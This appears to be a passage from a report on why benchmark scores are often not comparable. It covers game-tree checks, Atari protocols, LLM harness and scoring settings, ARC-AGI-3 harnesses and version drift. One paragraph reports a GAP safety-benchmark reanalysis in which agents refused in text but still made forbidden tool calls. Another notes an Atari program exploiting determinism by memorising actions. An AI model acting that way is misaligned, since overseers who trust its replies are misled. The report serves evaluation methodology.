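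These shifts can change the average length of a game, and so the number of playouts per second. In *Split Moves*, Kowalski and colleagues measured game length in breakthrough. Splitting each move into choosing a pawn and choosing its destination lengthened random games from an average of 64 moves to 73, counted as full moves of the ordinary game. When they also separated the choice of column from the choice of row, the average fell to 34.

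This finer split raised the speed about sixfold, from roughly 37,000 to 220,000 playouts per second. But the program computed only 3.2 times as many full-move positions per second. The remaining factor of about 1.9 came from shorter games, not faster reasoning.

### Counting move sequences

Few people can tell from two long descriptions in different languages whether the game trees match, so programmers compare numbers that isomorphic trees must share. The best known is perft, short for "performance test", which counts the legal move sequences of a given length. Chess has 20 sequences of length one, 400 of length two and 8,902 of length three.

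In tic-tac-toe, the first player has nine choices, the second has eight, and so on, so the numbers of possible move sequences at depths one to five are 9, 72, 504, 3,024 and 15,120. A program can produce all five counts even if its winning rule is wrong. The earliest possible win comes on the fifth move, so the rule first affects the count at depth six, because finished games have no continuations.

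| Depth | Correct rules | One diagonal missing from the winning lines | No winning lines at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| 3 | 504 | 504 | 504 |
| 4 | 3,024 | 3,024 | 3,024 |
| 5 | 15,120 | 15,120 | 15,120 |
| 6 | 54,720 | 55,440 | 60,480 |

Of the 15,120 sequences of length five, 1,440 end in a win, 180 for each of the eight lines. The other 13,680 each allow four further moves, which gives 54,720 sequences of length six. If a programmer forgets one diagonal, 180 finished games continue with four moves each, and the count is too high by 720. To find such an error, the programmer can count separately for each first move, choose a move with a wrong total, and repeat the process from the resulting position until they reach the position where the error occurs.

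If the perft counts differ at any depth, the game trees are not isomorphic, but equal counts don't prove that the games are the same. For example, a version of tic-tac-toe in which the player who completes a line loses has the same counts as the ordinary game at every depth, because perft doesn't record who wins.

A count from the opening position also can't go deep enough to detect different turn limits in chess. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Perft*, the standard count ignores draws by repetition, by the fifty-move rule and by insufficient material. Including the fifty-move rule would make no difference from the opening position, since it needs at least 100 single moves to take effect. The deepest count the wiki lists is for depth 15, which has about 2 × 10^21 sequences and took a cluster of graphics processors several days.

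Some errors appear only in rare positions. In *You gotta love Perft... just not too much!*, Bryant describes a rewrite of the chess program Colossus that had passed perft tests covering hundreds of billions of positions. Given a problem in which the shortest forced win takes 89 moves, the program reported a win in eight. One routine did not account for Black blocking a check by promoting a pawn, although it handled the equivalent move for White. Other programmers in the discussion suggested shallow counts from many starting positions. One preferred positions from real games, and another a few dozen artificial ones that test awkward rules.

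Agreement between programs does not show that they follow the official rules either. De Billoëz's forum discussion *Perft and theoretic draws (FIDE)* includes a chess position with 25 move sequences of length two under the official rules on drawn positions. One participant expected any program to count 28, and thought this was fine for testing move generation. It would also be good enough for comparing two programs, provided both ignore the same draws during the timed games.

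### Averages from random play

Kowalski and Szykuła also recommend comparing averages from random games, such as the score, the length and the number of legal moves. In tic-tac-toe, the first player wins 58.5 per cent of random games, the second wins 28.8 per cent and 12.7 per cent are draws. If completing a line loses instead, the first two figures swap, so comparing average scores reveals the difference that perft missed. Random games also run to the end, where turn limits take effect.

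This test is weak at finding rare errors, because the averages vary by chance. Suppose a faulty rule turns a win into a loss in one random game out of 10,000. A tester would need about 200 million games from each program to distinguish this reliably from chance. At the chess speeds measured in 2025, that would take RBG more than two days and Ludii about three weeks.

Two different games can also pass both tests. Suppose White has two possible first moves and Black's reply ends the game. In game A, Black has two replies to each move, one that wins and one that loses. In game B, Black's only reply to the first move loses, and all three replies to the second win. Both games have perft counts of 2 and 4. In random play, both games last two moves, give Black two replies on average, and end in a win for White half the time. With best play, however, Black wins game A and White wins game B.

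Comparing the complete game trees would settle whether two programs play the same game. This is easy for tic-tac-toe, whose tree has 549,946 positions, but impossible in practice for chess. No efficient method works for every game either. Miernik and colleagues proved that even deciding whether a game written in RG has a legal first move is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the length of the description. A general equivalence test would be at least as hard, because it could be used to decide whether a legal first move exists. One would add a trivial first move to the game and check whether the result is equivalent to a game with only that move.

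Kowalski and Szykuła found a bug in all existing GDL versions of amazons that had gone unnoticed through many experiments. It probably concerned the end of the game, since in 2019 the RBG team corrected a faulty ending condition in the ordinary GDL version before timing it. Perft from the opening position would be a poor way to find such a bug, because with more than 2,000 options per turn, a count to depth three covers billions of sequences, and nobody can lose amazons that quickly. Random games reach the end, but comparing the GDL versions with each other might not have revealed a fault they all shared. Comparing them with an independent version in another language is a better check. The bug also matters for speed tests, because the ending condition determines how long each random game lasts.

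### Objections to the definition

The definition may seem too strict, since most people would say that the split and ordinary versions of amazons are the same game because every turn has the same possible results. Smaller coding choices also break the correspondence. In reversi, a player with no legal move must pass, and a program can treat the pass as a move or skip the player automatically. In Arimaa, a player can often reach the same position by taking the same steps in a different order, and a program can list these orderings as one move or several.

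In *Split Moves*, Kowalski and colleagues give a looser definition of equivalence for such cases. They remove any mid-turn position from which no legal move can be completed, then join the partial moves into full ones. The two games are equivalent if the resulting tree is isomorphic to the ordinary game's tree. The split and ordinary versions of amazons are equivalent by this definition.

The looser definition is useful for deciding whether two programs offer players the same options, but it is unsuitable for speed tests, where splitting the turn in amazons changed the result almost fourteenfold. It should also be used with care in tests of playing strength. Kowalski and colleagues played search programs that split moves against otherwise similar ones that did not, in twelve board games with equal time per turn. The best splitting programs won more than 70 per cent of the time in about half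 of the games, but in some games, such as the mill game, splitting inside the search tree was consistently harmful. If a competition instead fixes the time per move, splitting a turn also gives the player more time to think.

Some rule differences are too small to matter. In the 2020 comparison, RBG and GDL ended English draughts in a draw after 20 moves without a capture or a move by an ordinary piece, while Ludii relied on a general turn limit. Kowalski and colleagues considered this minor because few random games end that way. Requiring identical game trees would rule out such comparisons for little benefit. It is better to run both variants on one system and report the difference, as Miernik and colleagues' figures make possible for Alquerque. The strict definition still helps identify which games need this test.

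Another objection is that isomorphic trees do not guarantee a fair comparison, because the same game can take more computation under one description than another. Soemers and colleagues' proof provides an extreme example. Their method turns every position in a game tree into a point on a board, and play moves markers between points. The board contains a separate copy of the tree for each player and one for the true position. Applied to tic-tac-toe, the method would replace a twelve-line description with a board of about 1.65 million points. The game would be equivalent, but Soemers and colleagues say the method is unlikely to be efficient for many real games.

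Large differences also occur between practical descriptions. Miernik and colleagues ran some games in RG twice, once from a description written for RG and once from an automatic translation of the RBG description. They tried to make the rules match and used the same reasoner for both.

| Game | Written for RG (playouts per second) | Translated from RBG (playouts per second) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
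| Breakthrough | 82,135 | 79,175 | 1.04 |
| Chess | 1,572 | 531 | 3.0 |
| Hex | 23,535 | 2,447 | 9.6 |
| Pentago | 43,875 | 500 | 88 |

A speed test therefore measures the description and the reasoner together. Kowalski and Szykuła suggest using the fastest available description of a game in each language. This is reasonable for finding out what each system can do, but the result then depends partly on how much effort people have put into optimising each description. The game trees must still match, because otherwise the reasoners would be doing different work even with perfectly optimised descriptions.

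Traditional games raise a different problem, because there may be no correct set of rules to match. Crist, Stephenson and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Ludii Games Database* that for most of history people learned games from other players, who settled the rules by consensus. Written rules became a major influence only in the industrial era. The database keeps separate rulesets from Alfonso X and Covarrubias for Alquerque, a game played in medieval Spain. Covarrubias, the later author, describes captures in more detail, but those details may not have applied in Alfonso's time.

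This is a serious problem for historians, but a smaller one for comparing programs. Isomorphism requires only that both programs use the same rules, which need not be the original or most popular ones. Researchers testing programs on Alquerque can choose one ruleset and publish its description, even if the historical evidence supports several.

Historians may need a different definition of a game than a speed test does. The same database lists medieval European chess separately from shatranj, the game it came from, because the two had different social meanings and later developed differently. Crist and colleagues describe the two games' rules as identical at the time, so a speed test could treat them as one game.

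## Unstated settings and scoring rules

Two teams can run identical tasks and still report scores that aren't comparable. One team may give the system more time or a better memory, or the teams may score the same answers differently. If a report omits such a choice, its test is an undocumented variant, meaning that it differs from other tests of the same name in ways the report does not state. The dispute over Ludii and RBG was mostly about differences in the rules of the games. In the cases below, the tasks are nominally the same, but the conditions or the scoring differ.

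### Atari games

Reinforcement learning researchers ran into this problem with video games. The Arcade Learning Environment, introduced in 2013, runs dozens of Atari 2600 console games. A program receives the screen image, chooses joystick actions and collects points. Its score is the total for one episode, which normally ends when the player loses the last life.

By 2017, hundreds of papers had used the environment. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) found that these papers followed many different protocols and often compared their scores anyway. One reason was that copying a rival's score from an earlier paper took much less time than rerunning the rival's program. Training a program on a single game took about a week on one graphics processor, according to *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel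 and Moutarde, 2019). A full set of 61 games therefore took more than a year of processor time.

Teams differed in how they handled lives. In many games the player has several, and some teams ended each training episode as soon as the player lost one. DQN, the DeepMind program that made the benchmark famous, was trained this way, although its test episodes ran to the end of the game. The program learns to predict how many points it can still collect. If the episode ends when a life is lost, the correct prediction at that moment is zero, so the program gets a clear signal that losing a life is bad. If play continues, losing one life has little immediate effect on the points. Machado and colleagues noted that ending episodes early can also harm performance. They recommended ending them only when the game is over, because information about lives is specific to each game.

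Frame skipping means repeating each chosen action for several frames of video, usually four or five. The program makes fewer decisions, which simplifies learning and speeds up the run, but reports of training length become ambiguous. With a skip of four, 200 million frames contain only 50 million decisions, so "50 million steps" could mean 200 million frames if a step is a decision, or 50 million if a step is a frame. Other papers counted training in episodes. In many games a better player survives longer, so a program that learned quickly also got more practice in the same number of episodes, which could exaggerate its lead.

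The console had no source of randomness, so each game began in the same state and the same actions always led to the same result. A program could therefore score well by memorising one good sequence of actions, without learning to respond to the screen. Different teams added randomness in different ways. Machado and colleagues recommended sticky actions, in which the environment sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the program's new choice. With a repeat probability of 0.25, a memorised sequence of 20 actions, each different from the one before, would have a probability of 0.75^20, or about 0.3 per cent, of running as planned. A program that watches the screen can often recover from a repeated action. Toromanoff and colleagues report that in the earlier tests, sticky actions drastically lowered the scores of a program that exploited the lack of randomness but did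 not hurt DQN.

The list of available actions also varied. Some teams gave the program only the actions that had an effect in the current game, while others gave it all 18 that the console allows. For some games, the shorter list also differed between versions of the standard Atari software, which caused an attempt to reproduce a Breakout result to fail.

### The time limit on an Atari game

The 2017 recommendations left out the maximum length of an episode. Machado and colleagues stopped each game after five minutes of play, but most other recent papers allowed 30 minutes. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, a good program never dies and collects points at a roughly steady rate. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that such a program will therefore score about six times as high under the 30-minute limit.

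A time limit can also hide real differences between programs. Three leading programs had almost exactly the same scores in Atlantis and Video Pinball because all of them were still playing when time ran out. Not every paper applied its limit correctly. Toromanoff and colleagues considered the highest published Atlantis score, 2,311,815, impossible to reach in 30 minutes, so it was almost certainly wrong.

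Toromanoff and colleagues measured the effect of these settings by training Rainbow, a program that combines six improvements to DQN, under the 2017 recommendations. They converted its scores to a scale where 0 per cent is random play and 100 per cent is the human world record, and summarised the results for 58 games.

| Test of Rainbow | Time limit | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
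| Original paper | 30 minutes | 4.20% | 24.10% |
| New training run | 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% |
| New training run | 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% |
| New training run | None | 2.83% | 24.54% |

At the same 30-minute limit, the median fell by 1.59 percentage points. When Toromanoff and colleagues trained DQN and Rainbow under identical conditions, the gap between them was only slightly larger, at 1.8 points. A table that mixed the two protocols could therefore hide most of the progress from DQN to Rainbow or make it look nearly twice as large. The experiment doesn't isolate the setting that caused the drop, because sticky actions, the treatment of lives and the list of actions all changed together. Toromanoff and colleagues also used their own version of Rainbow and trained it only once on most games, so differences in the code or chance may explain part of the drop.

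The scale was another scoring choice. Most papers set the 100 per cent mark at the score of a much weaker human player, and on that scale the original Rainbow had a median of about 200 per cent. The same game scores gave 4.2 per cent on the world-record scale, so the program looked superhuman only on the first scale.

Toromanoff and colleagues recommended removing the time limit but found that some games then never ended. In BattleZone, an emulator bug could freeze play, after which 20 hours of random actions neither scored points nor ended the game. They therefore stopped episodes after five minutes without points and capped them at 100 hours.

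### From a question to a score

Settings have similar effects on tests of language models. In the best-known case, from 2023, Meta's LLaMA-65B got two different scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. It scored 63.7 per cent with evaluation code from Berkeley and 48.8 per cent with lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source package. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) attributes the 14.9-point gap to how each program worded its prompts and extracted the answers. Neither score was published with its prompts and model outputs, so outsiders could not score one program's answers by the other's method.

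Before a harness scores a model's answer, it puts the test question into a prompt template, which supplies the instructions and layout. The research organisation Epoch AI compared the templates in four software packages for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Some included instructions to think step by step, some required a last line in a fixed format, and one called for only the letter of the answer. The packages' default temperatures, which control how random the model's output is, ranged from 0 to 1. These choices can affect how much the model reasons before answering and whether the harness can read the answer.

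For recent models, the prompt's wording may matter little on a test this simple. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, with different templates and temperatures and got average scores between 74 and 80 per cent. The test has only 198 questions, so Epoch AI could not distinguish these differences from chance. Older models were more sensitive to the template. Masters and colleagues list a case in which MMLU scores for Mistral and Mixtral models differed by up to 24.6 points between the best and worst templates.

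The harness must then determine the model's answer. Some harnesses let the model write freely and search its text for a label such as "B". If the model writes "the second option" instead, a simple search finds nothing, and the harness may mark a correct answer as wrong. Other harnesses calculate the model's probability for each possible answer and select the most probable one, without having the model write anything.

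The result then depends on what the harness treats as an answer. Suppose B is correct and the harness compares only the letters. If the model gives B a probability of 0.5 and C a probability of 0.3, it gets the question right. Another harness compares the full text of each answer. The text of B has six words, each with a probability of 0.7 given the words before it, so its probability is 0.7^6, or about 0.12. The text of C has two words with a probability of 0.5 each, so its probability is 0.25. This harness selects C and marks the same model wrong. Some harnesses correct for answer length, which is another setting to report.

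In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, through three popular evaluation packages with nominally the same settings. Its scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and by up to 22.7 points on BBQ, a test of social bias. One package compared answer letters, another compared answer texts, and the third used a combined format. Each package also drew its own sample of 300 questions, but sampling probably explains only a small part of such large gaps.

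### Runs that fail

The harness also needs a rule for runs that produce no usable answer, perhaps because a server rejected the request or the program crashed. Suppose a system solves 60 of 100 tasks and crashes on 20. Its score is 60 per cent if crashes count as failures and 75 per cent if they are left out.

Neither counting failed runs as failures nor leaving them out is always right. It is usually fair to deny a system credit when it crashes, but a fault in the evaluator's own server isn't evidence about the system. Leaving out failed runs can also inflate a system's score, because long and difficult tasks give it more opportunities to crash and are therefore more likely to be left out.

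SWE-bench Verified, for example, contains 500 problems from software projects, and a system must write a patch that fixes each one. Two public submissions used the same version of GPT-4o in different agents, SWE-agent and Agentless. SWE-agent submitted no patch for 50 problems, and Agentless submitted none for 4. Masters and colleagues calculated that Agentless led by 15.6 points if missing patches counted as failures, and by 13.3 points if only submitted patches were scored. The scoring rule therefore accounts for about a seventh of the published gap.

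Failures with commercial models often have a cause outside both the model and the harness. Epoch AI tested several open models through the companies that host them. Some hosts rejected requests because of rate limits, returned empty answers or cut answers off before the stated maximum length. In one case, the host did not receive the setting for how long the model should reason, so low, medium and high effort all gave the same performance.

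In an experiment to compare model hosts, Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. For its public benchmark results, it normally repeats requests until no errors remain. Both rules suit their purpose, but a reader who didn't know about them could blame the model for errors caused by the host.

### An audit of 50 code repositories

Masters and colleagues examined how the code in 50 popular repositories for training and evaluating language models and agents handled crashes, unreadable answers and failures of the grading program. They checked one fixed version of each repository. None showed the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs next to the main score.

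They sorted the repositories into groups, counting one twice because it handled two kinds of test differently. In 31 cases the code dropped failures without showing how many. In 11 it included them in the score without reporting them, and in 9 it recorded them somewhere other than beside the score. The last practice is much less harmful because a careful reader can still find the number.

When software hides failures by default, many published scores likely omit them, if only because the researchers never saw the count. However, the audit covers only what the software displays, and researchers can still count failures themselves and report them in a paper. Popular repositories are also not a random sample.

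The same study catalogued 37 cases, some involving cost or speed, in which two programs could give different values for the same or closely matched work. One method of counting tokens, the units providers use to bill for text, gave twice the total of another for the same request because it included text the provider had stored from an earlier request. On matched hardware, one training program took 3.1 times as long as another. Readers therefore need to know the counting rule when they compare systems by cost or speed, just as they do when they compare accuracy.

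Research papers often leave settings and scoring rules unstated. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began their audit after finding two reports on SWE-bench Verified whose results differed by about ten points for nominally the same model. The results came from different agent software, and after an afternoon of reading they still could not tell which figure to cite. They then graded how fully twelve well-known benchmark papers disclosed five kinds of information, including the harness, the model settings and the reasons for failures. On a scale from 0 to 1, the eight papers on agents averaged 0.38 and the four on simpler tests averaged 0.66.

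None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the models or identified the exact software image the agents worked in. A single auditor assigned all the grades, and some were debatable. For example, the original SWE-bench paper received a zero for its harness, although it tested models directly and had no agent to describe. The averages are therefore rough, but whether a paper reported its costs and software image is much less a matter of opinion.

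### Regrading the same outputs

Researchers who have saved a system's outputs can isolate the effect of the scoring rule by grading the same outputs under a different rule. Any change in score then comes from the rule, not from a different prompt or chance. Masters and colleagues did this for several public collections, applying to each at least two scoring rules that others had already published.

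| Benchmark | What the scoring rules disagreed about | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | How to run the tests | 0.6 points |
| GPQA (science questions) | How to extract the answer | 1.0 point |
| BrowseComp (web research) | Whether fixed rules or a language model judge the answer | 4.2 points |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Whether missing patches count | 2.3 points of a 15.6-point gap |
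| τ-bench (agents that use tools) | Whether to check the final database or the actions taken | 16.9 points |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | What counts as a pass | 20.9 points |

The largest change is on MLE-Bench, which gives agents past contests from the website Kaggle. The agents' entries passed 34.2 per cent of the time if a pass meant beating the median entry, but 13.3 per cent if it meant winning a gold medal. Either figure is clear if the report states which definition it used, but a table of "pass rates" that mixes the two is misleading.

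The τ-bench result is more troubling because both scoring rules are meant to measure whether an agent completed its task. One checks whether the database ends in the right state, and the other compares the agent's actions with a reference list. If an agent told to cancel an order looks it up twice first, the database will be correct, but the actions may not match the list. Switching between these rules reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of 2024. We can't tell from the outputs alone which model was better, because that depends on whether unnecessary or unusual actions should count against an agent.

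Masters and colleagues conclude that scoring rules matter more as tasks become more complex. The table fits this conclusion, which is plausible because a long task offers more things to count, such as partial results, intermediate actions and failed attempts. But the study covered only six benchmarks and included only collections to which several rules could apply. The 20.9-point change shows how large the effect can be, but not the typical error in a published score.

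A scoring rule may also miss behaviour that readers care about. Masters and colleagues reanalysed GAP, a safety benchmark for agents that use tools. In 4,855 cases the agent's written reply counted as safe, but in 1,002 of them (about 21 per cent) the agent also made a forbidden tool call, which a score based only on the text would miss. Nearly all of those 1,002 replies openly refused the harmful request.

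### Whether settings decide which model is safer

Li and colleagues asked whether someone could change how models rank on safety-related tests just by choosing among ordinary settings. They tested three small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, on five benchmarks with about 295 questions each. They varied the prompt template (four versions), the randomness of the output (three levels), the number of worked examples in the prompt (none, three or five) and the method of extracting answers (free text or probabilities). Some combinations were not possible, which left 48 configurations for four of the benchmarks and 12 for CrowS-Pairs.

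For each pair of models, they counted the configurations in which each model scored higher. They call the smaller count divided by the total number of configurations the rank-flip rate. If model A wins in 30 of 48 configurations and model B wins in the other 18, the rate is 18/48, or 37.5 per cent. A rate of zero means no configuration reverses the result, and 50 per cent means the configurations split evenly. The table gives the rate for the most contested pair on each benchmark. The last column excludes configurations that use the most random output setting or a template that asks for step-by-step reasoning, because neither is a standard default on these tests.

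| Benchmark | Subject | Highest rank-flip rate | Orders of the three models reached, out of six | Rate without the two less standard settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 47.9% | 5 | 40.7% |
| BBQ | Social bias | 43.8% | 4 | 40.7% |
| ToxiGen | Implicit hate speech | 35.4% | 5 | 44.4% |
| XSTest | Refusing harmless requests | 29.2% | 6 | 33.3% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 25.0% | 3 | 0% |

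On XSTest, an evaluator could produce any ranking of the three models through the choice of settings. Five of the six rankings were still possible when the setting with the most random output was excluded. On CrowS-Pairs, no two models changed places when the two less standard settings were excluded.

The combined TruthfulQA figure of 47.9 per cent is partly explained by how answers were extracted. The order of the models never changed when Li and colleagues used only probabilities, but it changed 36.1 per cent of the time when they used only free text. These separate figures are more useful than the combined one for anyone who treats the two methods as different tests.

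Some of the reversals may also be due to chance. Li and colleagues counted a model as ahead however small its lead, and with 295 questions a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about three points. They repeated four TruthfulQA configurations on smaller samples of the questions, and the order of the models stayed essentially the same. This makes chance a less likely explanation for those four, but they did not check the other configurations and benchmarks this way.

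The study supports the conclusion that, for small models with similar abilities, a claim that one is safer than another should state the settings used. It doesn't show how often settings would reverse the order of today's leading models, or of two models with very different scores. Researchers could test a new comparison by repeating it under several common configurations and reporting whether the winner changes.

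### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

Large effects of this kind still occur with the most capable models. ARC-AGI-3, which the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it needs compared with human testers.

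In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the run used a "provider adapter", a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the model scored 70.3 per cent, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

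The setups differ in what the model can remember. Models like this one write private reasoning before they act. The standard harness discards that reasoning after each move and keeps only the model's visible notes. When OpenAI examined the harness in July, the harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The adapted harness keeps the private reasoning and, when the history gets too long, replaces the history with a summary, a feature OpenAI calls compaction.

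OpenAI had argued for this change after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8 per cent in the official test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a model that had to work out each game again after every move. On the public games, retaining the model's reasoning and enabling compaction raised its score from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut the text it generated to a sixth.

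ARC Prize at first defended its single standard. According to The Decoder, it replied that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. But when GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with and without such settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
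|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the reasoning effort shifted scores by up to 45 points on the standard harness but hardly at all on the adapted one. A score from the standard harness would therefore be nearly impossible to interpret if the effort level were not reported. The adapted runs also cost less at every effort level, so their higher scores did not come from more spending.

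In the same statement, ARC Prize explains that the standard harness compares models using the same minimal interface, while the adapted one tests how well a model performs with the memory features its provider designed for it. ARC Prize still believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. It now reports both kinds of score and promises in its testing policy to label them clearly.

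### What an adapted setup can show

OpenAI argues that the adapted setup shows what its models can actually do. This is convincing for ordinary use, because OpenAI trains its models to retain their reasoning and uses the same two settings in its own products. The standard score therefore underestimates what a customer would get. The human testers could also remember their earlier thoughts between moves. Using the same interface for every model can still handicap some more than others if they depend more on what it removes.

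The defence would be much weaker for a harness built for the benchmark itself. According to the company blog Noqta, ARC Prize found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness designed for particular public games, scored 97.1 per cent on one game and 0 per cent on another. François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, would prohibit harnesses made to solve the benchmark but allow general settings available to every user of a provider's service. OpenAI's two settings meet his standard, since they contain no information about the games.

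The software around a model can greatly raise its score. Strands Agents, which develops an agent harness, reports 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5 with that harness, compared with an official score of 30.16 per cent. The whole difference can be attributed to the harness only if both runs used the same games. Even so, a score obtained with a custom harness should be attributed to the model and harness together.

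The result depended on the model as well as the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly drew attention to GPT-6 Astra's standard score of 62.7 per cent, but its headline overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two memory features in OpenAI's July experiment and reached only 38.3 per cent, although that was on the public games. GPT-6 Astra also did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the standard harness.

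Which scores can be compared depends on the question. In a comparison of two models, both runs should use the same harness, games and scoring rule, and the report should state the reasoning effort. For agents that write software, Epoch AI similarly recommends using one standard setup to compare models and the leading products to find out what is currently possible. Two adapted scores can be compared as results for two products if both setups rely on general features and the reports describe them. The difference between a model's standard and adapted scores measures the effect of the setup.

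Comparing one model's adapted score with another's standard score is misleading because the difference includes the effect of the adaptation. GPT-6 Astra's adapted score of 99.9 per cent is 92 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's standard score of 7.8 per cent. When both models used the standard harness, the improvement was 55 points, which is still very large.

The choice of harness can change which model leads. Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard harness, about nine points more than GPT-6.2 Astra. In ARC Prize's list of results, Fable 5.2 has 97.72 per cent, evidently from an adapted run, and GPT-6.2 has 100 per cent. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so the gap of about two points between the adapted results is weak evidence that either model is better.

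Two scores with the same harness label may come from runs with different prompts or spending limits. When ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 4.8, it changed the standard prompt to invite the model more explicitly to carry notes forward. It said in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* that it would not retest the six earlier models because doing so would cost about $40,000. Its testing policy limits each run to $10,000, but the published GPT-6 Astra runs cost between about $17,000 and $50,000. A spending limit can end a run early and lower its score, so anyone comparing Astra with an earlier model needs to know which limit applied to each.

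## Benchmarks and models that change over time

Version drift is change over time in a benchmark, its software or the tested model while the name stays the same. ARC Prize's changes to its prompt and spending limit are small examples. Drift is easy to miss because each score may be correct for the test that produced it. The error arises when someone puts an old score and a new one in the same table.

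Four things can change over time. Maintainers may rewrite a benchmark's tasks or the rewards that programs learn from. The developers of the underlying game or physics simulator may release an update, even if the benchmark's code stays the same. A company that hosts a language model may replace it with a revised version. If one language model grades another's answers, researchers may have to switch to a new grader.

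### Gym's version numbers

In 2016, OpenAI released Gym, a collection of environments for reinforcement learning with a website for sharing scores. Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) guaranteed in *OpenAI Gym* that any change to an environment would come with a new version number, because results from before and after the change would not be comparable. In their example, if the behaviour of CartPole-v0, in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart, changed, the environment would be renamed CartPole-v1.

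This rule puts the version in the name that researchers type to load the environment, so they are likely to know which version they used. It works only if the maintainers always follow it and the environment's behaviour depends only on code they control. The maintainers of Meta-World, another collection of environments, changed its rewards without making the change clear to users. In Gym itself, a new release of a third-party physics engine caused a problem.

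### Meta-World's two sets of rewards

Meta-World has 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or moving an object to a target. Researchers use it to test whether a single program can learn many tasks. In the MT10 and MT50 tests, the program trains on 10 or 50 tasks and then attempts those same tasks. In ML10 and ML45, it trains on 10 or 45 tasks and then has to adapt to five new ones. The score is the average success rate.

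During training, the program also receives a reward at every step, for example for moving the gripper closer to an object. The developers based the original rewards, now called V1, on a single reward for picking up and placing an object. They later overwrote them with a new set, V2. In the pick-and-place task, V1 rewards range from slightly below zero to about 1,200 per step, while V2 rewards range from 0 to 10.

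The rewards do not count towards the score, but they affect what the program learns. Suppose one network predicts the future reward in two tasks, one worth 1,000 points and the other worth 10, and its predictions are off by 10 per cent in both, or 100 points and 1 point. If training penalises the square of the error, as is common, the first task counts 10,000 times as much as the second, which the network may then learn poorly. The designers of V2 tried to avoid this by giving all the tasks rewards of similar size.

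Some papers then compared scores from V1 with scores from V2. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) reran the methods with both sets of rewards to find out how much this mattered. They wrote their own code for each method and took the settings from the original papers. They trained each method with ten random seeds and tested it 50 times per task, once for each goal location. To limit the influence of unusually good or bad runs, they reported the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the results.

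The table shows success rates in per cent for three methods that differ in how tasks share parts of a network. The published figures come from the 2024 paper that introduced MOORE.

| Method | Rewards behind the published score | MT10 published | MT10 rerun, V1 | MT10 rerun, V2 | MT50 published | MT50 rerun, V1 | MT50 rerun, V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization (2020) | V1 | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 | 61.0 | 60.6 | 65.8 |
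| PaCo (2022) | V2 | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 | 57.3 | 18.6 | 58.4 |
| MOORE (2024) | V2 | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 | 72.9 | 61.2 | 65.3 |

In the published MT10 comparison, MOORE scored 16.9 points higher than Soft Modularization, but MOORE was trained with the V2 rewards and Soft Modularization with the V1 rewards. When both were trained with the same rewards, Soft Modularization scored higher, by 10.0 points with V1 and 1.7 points with V2. PaCo fell from second place to last with either version of the rewards.

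The V2 rewards explain most of this reversal. The gap between the two methods shifted by 18.6 points between the published comparison and the V2 rerun. Soft Modularization's score rose by 13.1 points because it now had the V2 rewards. The other 5.5 points came from MOORE, which scored below its published 88.7 per cent in the rerun. If MOORE had matched that score, it would still have led by 3.8 points. The rerun is therefore strong evidence against a 17-point advance, but weak evidence that Soft Modularization is the better method.

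The MT50 result is less certain, because McLean and colleagues give two different V2 figures for MOORE. Their main comparison gives 65.3 per cent, level with Soft Modularization, but their appendix gives 72.0 per cent, which is close to the published score and would put MOORE six points ahead. They also list two published MT10 scores for PaCo, 85.4 and 71.6 per cent, and their own result of 73.6 per cent is close only to the lower one.

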